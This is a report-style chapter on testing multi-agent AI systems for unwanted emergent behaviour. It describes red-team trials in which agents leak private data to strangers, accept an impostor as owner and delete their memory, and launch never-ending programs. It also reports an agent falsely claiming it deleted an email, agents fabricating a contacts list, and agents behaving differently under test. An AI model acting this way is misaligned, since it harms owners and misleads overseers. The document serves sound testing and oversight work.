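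The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), issued in February, also lists emergent behaviour among the areas in which test results should inform developers. The same office issued the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) in September. Developmental testing takes place while engineers can still change the design. If tests show that a relay needs more frequent position updates, engineers can add them then, whereas adding them to a finished fleet could mean replacing every radio.

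### Room to adapt

Many people want AI agents because the agents can find their own way of doing things. If testers approve a fixed set of tactics in advance, agents may have to use those tactics even when better ones are available.

This is a good objection to specifying how the agents must move or divide their work, but a much weaker one to specifying the effect they must achieve. In the simulations by Fraser and colleagues, disrupted swarms formed less regular patterns than the grid that appeared with perfect communication. With moderate disruption, they still covered about as much ground, so they would have passed a test that required coverage but failed one that required the grid. The relay requirement allows the drones to form any pattern that covers enough ground and keeps everyone connected.

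Testing for an effect can still discourage flexibility if developers tune the system too closely to the test. Porter and colleagues point out that a system designed around one particular sensor may perform very well until somebody replaces that sensor. They suggest swapping the sensor during testing and recording how far performance falls and how much time, data and computing power the system needs to recover. A buyer can then see whether a higher-scoring system achieved its score by giving up the ability to adapt.

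It can also be hard to tell whether an adaptation is useful. Richard and colleagues imagine a command system that changes its priorities, either because it has received new intelligence or because it has misunderstood what the commander wanted. The new list of priorities would look the same in either case. Measuring the intended effect may not be enough, because the adaptation may harm something that nobody is measuring. For example, relay drones might improve coverage by moving away from a hospital. Testers need a record of what information the agents used, and users need a way to object.

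When agents adapt outside the tested conditions, an operator can let them experiment within limits and have them return to the validated tactic if the results get worse. The relay drones could try a new pattern but go back to the 60-to-70-metre rule if coverage fell below the requirement for more than a minute. If the new pattern keeps doing better, the testers can name it and validate it as a separate tactic.

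## Searching for unwanted emergent behaviour

Testers searching for unwanted emergent behaviour have no list of cases to work through, whereas testers validating a wanted tactic know what they are looking for and can repeat the test until they are confident in the result. OpenAI's agents, for example, left one another messages in a store of software packages, and somebody would have had to imagine that behaviour before writing a test for it.

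Demonstrations cannot prove that a system will never behave in an unwanted way. Tate and Sparrow point out that a marksman can prove their ability to hit a six-inch target at 400 metres by hitting one, but nothing an infantryman does can prove that they will never shoot a civilian. Armies don't ask for such proof, because they rely on screening and training. The designers of an autonomous system have to build in the restraint that screening and training give people, and somebody may then want convincing evidence that it works. Military programmes usually concentrate on identified risks that they consider reasonably likely (around 5% or more). For autonomous systems, they would need evidence that catastrophes that nobody has identified are extremely rare.

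*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the same imbalance in tests of what an agent can do. One example proves that the agent has an ability, but proving that it lacks the ability would take exhaustive testing, and the agent may behave differently when it is being tested.

It is sometimes possible to prove that a system will not show a particular unwanted effect. Testers can try every path through a very simple program, and engineers can rule out some effects by design, such as deadlocks and flooded job queues. But these guarantees cover only effects that somebody has already identified.

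### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a system's behaviour depends on 20 factors, such as the number of agents, the wording of their instructions and the network delay, and each factor has three possible settings. There are 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. At one test per second, trying them all would take about 110 years. Testing each combination once might still miss unwanted behaviour, because AI agents can act differently each time they run.

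Testers can instead run a random sample. If the chance of failure in one run is *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, testers can rule out any value of *p* that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 3,000 runs without a failure support the claim that fewer than 1 run in 1,000 fails. A company that uses the system 10,000 times a day could still have nearly ten failures a day. To support "fewer than one in a million", it would need three million clean runs.

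The claim holds only for the conditions tested, and only if they occur in the same proportions in use. Three thousand runs with four agents give no bound on the failure rate for a group of forty. The runs must also be independent, and they are not if the agents carry memories from one run to the next. Finally, testers must be able to recognise a failure. If they look only for crashes, they could miss price fixing by the agents and record all 3,000 runs as free of failures.

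The formula does not apply to a directed search, in which testers choose cases they expect to cause failures. Ten failures in 100 such tests don't mean that the system fails 10% of the time, and 100 tests without a failure don't show that the rate is below 3%. Testers therefore need to search for problems and, separately, to sample normal use.

### Statistical designs

Design of experiments is a branch of statistics that chooses a small number of tests from which engineers can infer how a system would perform in all the others. Engineers can use it for a new car tyre, for example, because physics tells them how grip varies with temperature, water and road surface. According to Tate and Sparrow, the method copes with a huge number of combinations only under four conditions:

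- Testers know which factors matter.
- There are not too many of them.
- Performance changes smoothly between the tested points.
- Testers know in advance where a small change in a factor could change performance sharply.

Tate and Sparrow expect that autonomous systems will generally not meet all four, and later experiments with AI agents support this. Itkin found that putting a tally of opinions in the prompt changed how readily large groups agree, and few testers would have listed that tally as a factor. Each added agent brings more settings. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, a slight change in the majority force near the threshold decides whether a group forms a lasting majority.

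Some engineers use these designs to look for emergence anyway. In 2025, Haugen, Kokkula and colleagues tested a simulated uncrewed rescue boat that must spot a vessel in distress (*Detection of Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior Considering Operational Factors*). The Norwegian company Kongsberg had calibrated their simulator against sea trials.

They started with 12 factors that experts thought might matter, including wind, visibility and the resolution of the boat's camera. In 16 runs, with each factor set high or low, six factors showed an effect. After discussing this with the experts, the researchers tried five settings each for the wind, the waves, the visibility and the other vessel's position, heading and speed. The boat missed the vessel in 1 of 25 runs with a low-resolution camera and in 7 of 25 with a high-resolution one. The researchers then ran sets of eight tests around suspicious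 combinations of settings, moving further from or closer to each combination to find where the failures stopped.

This took 259 tests, whereas full coverage at the same settings would have taken 52,315. Starting from ideal conditions and changing one factor at a time would have found none of the failures.

For one group of settings, the researchers also ran all 64 combinations and found 40 failures, only six of which their eight-test design had caught. The full set revealed effects that depended on several factors at once. The researchers had chosen their design on the assumption that such effects were probably negligible, which is questionable when searching for emergent behaviour.

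A failure with the low-resolution camera is harder to interpret. It occurred in one of eight tests, in excellent visibility. When the researchers shifted every factor by 0.08% of its range, all eight new tests failed, but when they shifted every factor by 0.16%, none did. If the region of failure is that narrow in all six directions, it fills at most about one part in 10¹⁵ of the space, and eight tests would almost certainly have missed it. It seems more likely that there are many such regions, that this one is narrow in only one direction, or that the simulator malfunctions at those values. Haugen and colleagues conclude that the boat should be robust with this camera throughout its operating range, but either of the first two explanations would make that doubtful.

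They also define unwanted emergence as any combination of settings that makes the mission fail in a way experts find unintuitive. This definition covers more than interactions between components, since it can include a fault in a single component, such as a camera that cannot see a distant ship.

Haugen and colleagues used a statistical design as a first sweep and followed up what it found. Their study therefore doesn't refute Tate and Sparrow, who doubted that such a design could describe an autonomous system's performance everywhere. Haugen and colleagues recommend the method for systems that are not safety-critical, when resources are limited. They had a trusted simulator, experts who could name likely factors, and a result that was either a detection or a miss. Testers of a team of AI agents that write to one another in ordinary language will often have none of these advantages.

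### Covering every pair

Combinatorial interaction testing looks only for combinations of settings that cause failures and does not try to describe performance. *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) explains that testers list the factors, the settings of each, any combinations they must avoid, and the largest number of factors whose joint effects they want to cover. A program then generates a covering array, a table in which each row is one test and every allowed combination up to that size appears in at least one row.

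For 20 factors with three settings each, fewer than 20 well-chosen tests can cover every combination of settings for any two factors. There are 190 pairs of factors and nine combinations for each pair, or 1,710 in all, but each test covers 190 of them at once. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors, so a few more factors add few tests.

Tests that cover every pair of settings are certain to trigger a failure that two settings together always cause, but they may miss one that needs three particular settings. They may also miss a failure that occurs only some of the time. If a pair of settings makes a team of agents fail in one run out of ten, testers need 29 runs containing that pair for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Testers also have to know the factors beforehand and reduce continuous quantities, such as distance, to a few values.

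Lanus and colleagues illustrate their framework with an imaginary network of satellites that watches shipping, so they have no failures to report. They propose testing small parts exhaustively, using covering arrays as engineers join the parts together, and choosing tests of the whole network one at a time. To choose each of these last tests, they would use a statistical model of the results so far to estimate where performance is most uncertain or looks most interesting. This adaptive step comes closest to exploratory testing, because each result guides the next test.

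### Evolving an opponent

A program can also learn to cause trouble. In *Testing the limits of emergent behavior in MAS* (2006), Kidney and Denzinger tested a team of simulated rescue robots that students had programmed for a course. The robots had 50 rounds to dig earthquake survivors out of rubble, and some pieces needed two or more robots digging at once.

The method needs a runnable system, tester agents that can act in the same environment, and a score. Kidney and Denzinger put two tester robots beside two student robots and gave each tester a random list of actions. They ran the simulation and scored each pair of lists by how few survivors the students' robots rescued. The program then combined and altered the more successful lists and discarded the worst. It often changed the action just before the students' robots scored a point. It kept seven pairs of lists at a time and repeated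 the process for ten generations, which took about five hours. In separate searches, the program evolved testers to help the students' robots instead.

The table shows the students' score in each simulated world. When two copies of the student team worked in the same world, it shows the better score.

| World | Alone | With a copy of the team | With evolved helpers | With evolved opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
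| Special 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Special 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Special 3 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Random 1 | 11 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Random 2 | 12 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Random 3 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 10 |

Low scores alone don't prove that anything strange happened, because a rival team can get in the way. But recordings from the first and third special worlds show that when an opponent came near, the students' robots did not try to dig out survivors they could have reached alone. Eventually they stopped doing anything, although they had the time and energy to rescue more people. Perhaps they were waiting for help. In the other worlds, they recognised that the newcomers would not cooperate and went on without them.

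The opponents were much simpler than the robots they defeated, since they only had to follow a fixed list of actions that led to one bad outcome. This is encouraging for testers of complicated systems. But evolution finds only what the score rewards, so a search for low rescue counts would miss robots that rescued everybody and blocked the ambulances. The search also doesn't measure how often real teammates would behave like the opponents. If it fails, as it did in the second special world, it may just have been too short.

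### Listing every small scenario

Monterey Phoenix is a modelling tool from the US Naval Postgraduate School. Engineers describe what each component can do and which events must precede others. The tool then generates every sequence of events that fits the description, up to a chosen size, and people read the results. Giammarco built a method on the tool that, according to Haugen and colleagues, combines automation with human reasoning. They report Giammarco's judgement that the method is feasible for designers in industry, but do not say how many problems it has exposed.

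Suppose two drones are looking for a missing walker. A drone that finds the walker hovers overhead to mark the spot, and a drone whose partner runs low on battery takes over the partner's area. Each drone either finds the walker or does not, and either has enough battery or runs low, which gives four histories per drone and 16 scenarios for the pair. In one of them, a drone finds the walker and then flies away because its partner is low on battery. Each rule is sensible on its own, and somebody reading all 16 scenarios would probably notice the conflict between them.

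Ten drones would have more than a million scenarios, so users keep the models small and assume that most design faults also occur in small cases. This is often true, but not for effects that appear only above a certain group size. In Flint and colleagues' word game, for example, one model's groups reversed their preference only when they had six or more members. The tool also can't produce an event that the engineers left out, and most AI agents have more than four possible histories.

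### Breaking messages on purpose

In fault injection, testers run the assembled system and deliberately introduce a fault. Reid and colleagues suggest making a subagent unavailable, corrupting an intermediate result, delaying a reply, or having two tools return contradictory answers. The testers then observe whether the system stops the fault from spreading, recovers from it or makes it worse. For example, if a wrong invoice leads the agents to rewrite the supplier's record to match it, their interaction has added a new harm.

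Adding an agent that lies persuasively is a useful way to test a group discussion. Reid and colleagues cite research in which a single adversarial agent reduced the accuracy of a group debate by 10 to 40 percentage points and moved more than 30% of the group towards a false answer. They also cite a study by Barrak of a chain of agents that planned a task, carried it out and criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

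Testers choose which faults to inject, so they may miss behaviour that starts when everything is working. They can also waste time on faults that would never occur. Records of past failures in similar systems are a good source of realistic faults, but Reid and colleagues point out that such records are scarce because companies have little reason to publish failures they caught internally.

### Letting agents run for days

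Reid and colleagues warn that question-and-answer tests generally can't reveal effects that take time to develop, and recommend running the complete system in a sandbox over many rounds. Testers would start with a few agents and a limited choice of actions, and add more as they come to trust their controls.

Running agents for a long time can reveal unwanted emergent behaviour, as it did in the AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage. Agents from several companies share a group chat and files, and each has its own computer and a lasting memory. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet found nothing, but created an empty file with a name suggesting that it held 93 exported contacts. Every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched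 for the list over four days, spending more than eight hours each, although people repeatedly told them that it did not exist.

The invention was o3's error, and testing o3 alone might have revealed its tendency to make things up. The false evidence was emergent because a second agent had to create a file that a third could mistake for confirmation. A one-hour test could have caught the invention but not the four-day search. Mixing models from different companies did not prevent the search.

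Long runs are expensive, so researchers may manage only a few. One run can show that a failure is possible, but it gives almost no idea of how common the failure is. A sandbox leaves out much of the real world, and agents change the environment that later tests are supposed to imitate.

### Two weeks of trying to break things

Human testers can try things that a simulation's designers did not include. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues invited 20 AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break a small group of agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a language model a memory, tools and messaging accounts. They had email, a chat server and permission to run any command on their own virtual machines.

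The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches and described 11 cases. In one, an agent refused to reveal a social security number from its owner's email, but forwarded the whole email, including the number, when a stranger asked for the email instead. In another, an agent refused to obey a researcher who had adopted its owner's display name, because the researcher's account number had not changed. When the researcher opened a new private channel under the same name, the agent accepted the researcher as its owner and deleted its own memory files.

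A tester could have found both failures with one agent and one stranger. The clearest interaction between agents came when a researcher told two of them, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages. They talked for about an hour, designed a coordination protocol, and set up a program to check for new messages indefinitely. The exchange was predictable from the instruction, but the researcher had not asked for the protocol or the permanent program.

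An earlier conversation between the same two agents went wrong in a way that would have been hard to list in advance. Flux read its own chat messages, mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself, and began publishing its source code so that the two could compare. Ash worked out what was happening but did nothing. Flux resolved the confusion after about six minutes.

Shapira and colleagues did not estimate failure rates, because one counterexample proves that a weakness exists. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting strangers talk to an agent directly, so some of the breaches were foreseeable. The results of open-ended trials also depend on who takes part, because AI researchers think of attacks that most customers would not, but may never try something a confused customer might do.

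### Recognising a problem nobody defined

Testers must be able to recognise unwanted behaviour when they see it. Lanus and colleagues note that it may be impossible to define correct behaviour for a complete system in changing conditions. Testers can still look for signs that would be suspicious in almost any system, such as growing costs with no finished work, actions outside an agent's permissions, or programs that keep running after their task is over.

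Another sign is a report that does not match reality. Ash, an agent in the *Agents of Chaos* trial, claimed to have deleted a secret email. It had instead wiped its own email software, and its owner found the message still in the online mailbox. A tester who read only the agent's report would have recorded a success. Testers should therefore check files, mailboxes and payments directly.

The no-interaction baseline also helps, because testers can compare costs, speed and results with and without interaction before they know what kind of harm to expect. A large difference in either direction is worth investigating. In Kidney and Denzinger's experiment, unusual runs stood out by their score, and watching them revealed the paralysis.

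A long run can produce far more text than people can read, so testers increasingly have an AI model read it first. That model may miss the same problems that the agents miss. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Using a model from a different family should help somewhat, and so should having people read a random sample of the transcripts that the model marked as normal.

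Suspicious signs can also be false alarms. Before Shapira and colleagues set up the hour-long exchange between Ash and Flux, the two agents had appeared to be stuck in an endless conversation, and an alarmed owner shut Flux down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages.

### Finding the cause

Once testers have confirmed a problem, they need to know what caused it. Tate and Sparrow imagine a system that sometimes fails to warn its crew of a threat. The sensors may have missed the threat, or the software may have misidentified it, rated it unimportant or suppressed the warning. These faults look the same from outside. Engineers traditionally work backwards from a bad outcome to the conditions that could cause it, but they generally can't determine which inputs would make a large neural network produce a given output. Testers therefore need records from inside the system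 and a description of what each module should have been doing at the time.

Reid and colleagues distinguish three obstacles to tracing the cause of harm when several agents are involved. The record may be incomplete, or it may be complete but too tangled for anyone to identify the decisive step. There may also be no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable, in which case the only accurate answer is that the agents caused it together. Better logs help with the first two obstacles. They should identify each running copy of an agent, since ten copies of one model may be doing different things, and record both what a message said and how the agent interpreted it.

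Testers can check a suspected cause by changing it and running the system again. When a test of 20 factors from a covering array fails, any of 190 pairs of settings could be the cause. If the failure is consistent and comes from a pair, testers can rule out every pair that also appears in a successful test, then design further tests to distinguish between the rest. With AI agents, a problem may occur in only some runs, so testers have to compare rates instead. If it occurs in 20 of 50 runs with a particular agent present and in 2 of 50 without it, the agent almost certainly contributes.

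That does not make the agent faulty. Removing either bookseller's program would have stopped the price spiral, although each program was doing what its owner had asked. Tate and Sparrow make a similar point about two modules that each meet their specifications but don't work together. Engineers could change either module, or add a monitor that steps in when the two clash, though the monitor would need testing too. Only experiments will show which option works best.

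### When to stop

No number of tests can prove that a system has no unwanted behaviour left to find. Tate and Sparrow wrote in 2018 that nobody knew a general way to determine how much testing an autonomous system needs, or even whether the testing already done was enough. They proposed a standard inspired by the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should test a theory by trying to refute it. By this standard, a system is dependable to the extent that people have tried as hard as they can to prove it undependable and failed.

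The standard is sensibly based on effort rather than a clean record, but somebody still has to decide how much effort is enough. For random samples of normal use, testers can choose a tolerable failure rate in advance and stop when 3/*n* falls below it, where *n* is the number of runs without a failure. If they change the system to fix a failure, they should start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

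In directed searches, testers can track how many new kinds of problem they find per day. The number may fall because the testers are tired or have exhausted one method, so they should switch methods before concluding that few problems are left. Colleagues can also secretly plant problems to check how well the search works. If the testers find only five of 20 planted harmful interactions, finding no other problems is weak evidence that none exist. Reid and colleagues recommend a similar check on human supervisors, in which testers slip known errors into the stream of work and count how many the supervisors catch.

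Two teams that search separately can estimate how many problems both have missed. Suppose one team finds 12 problems and the other finds 10, with six in common. The second team found half of the first team's problems, so its 10 are probably about half of all the problems, which suggests a total of 20. Together the teams have found 16, leaving about four. The number missed is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy problems.

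The possible harm should determine how long to search for unwanted behaviour. A company can reasonably stop early with agents that suggest meeting times, since a person can cancel a bad meeting. It should search much longer before letting agents make payments. If it lacks the resources to do so, it can reduce the amount they are allowed to spend.

### Systems with several owners

When one organisation owns all the agents, it can test them together, and Reid and colleagues make it responsible for every control. Most companies will face a more complicated situation. A firm may believe it runs a closed system with human customers, then find that some customers have sent their own AI agents. Its earlier tests will not have covered the combined system.

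If several organisations connect their agents under shared rules, no participant can test the whole system alone. A retailer can't copy its supplier's agent into a laboratory, and the supplier may regard the agent's instructions as a trade secret. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agreement between the organisations should require joint tests, in a shared environment where each brings its own agents and all see the results. Where that isn't possible, a company can build plausible imitations of the others' agents. Either bookseller could have discovered the price spiral by testing its program against an imitation rival that based its prices on the program's. But the seller would have had to think of such a rival, and testers generally learn less from imitations than from the real agents.

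The operator of the marketplace or platform is usually best placed to organise the joint tests, because it can see traffic between participants and set conditions for joining. It may also earn money from that traffic, so participants have reason to want access to the results. Porter and colleagues' proposal for a central body to do most emergence testing would suit military services, which have a common superior, but competing companies have no such authority above them.

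On the open internet, there may be no agreement and no operator. Reid and colleagues advise companies to treat unknown agents as potentially hostile, to test against people playing hostile agents, and to limit what their own agents can do. These precautions protect each company from the others but do little about harm that arises from the whole population of agents, such as when thousands of shopping agents switch insurers at the same moment. Nobody currently has the job of testing for this kind of harm.

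### What is left to monitoring

Testing before use cannot cover conditions that do not exist yet. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other agents. Six months later, it is competing with dozens for scarce places, and the test results no longer apply. Lanus and colleagues would therefore continue testing during operation, repeating tests when engineers change the software, the agents learn, or hardware wears out, and feed the results into the next design.

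Everyday use also adds evidence. If a system completes 300,000 monitored tasks without a failure, its failure rate in those conditions is probably below 1 in 100,000. But if the monitor detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 1 in 50,000. An operator should therefore test the monitor with planted failures before relying on a lack of reported failures.

Monitoring is most useful when it can also stop the harm. Reid and colleagues suggest limits on spending and on the number of agents, automatic expiry for agents whose supervisor has shut down, and circuit breakers that pause trading when many agents act in unison. None of these requires anyone to predict the exact behaviour. A spending limit, for example, would limit the loss from a runaway purchase whether the cause was a price spiral, deception or a misunderstanding. Human supervisors can investigate the cases these limits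 catch, provided there are few enough to review properly.

A company that watches only its own agents may miss a pattern that spans several companies. For example, if agents moved from one insurer to the next in a cycle, each insurer would see only its own customers leaving or arriving, and detecting the cycle would require data from all the insurers. Reid and colleagues suggest pooled monitoring and compulsory sharing of incident reports among participants.

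Some harm is done before a monitor can respond. If an agent sends confidential records to another company, shutting the agent down will not get them back. Reid and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for automated deals, so that people have time to cancel. Data must be protected before the message is sent, for example by giving the agent placeholders instead of customers' real details and having separate software fill in those details only for approved recipients.
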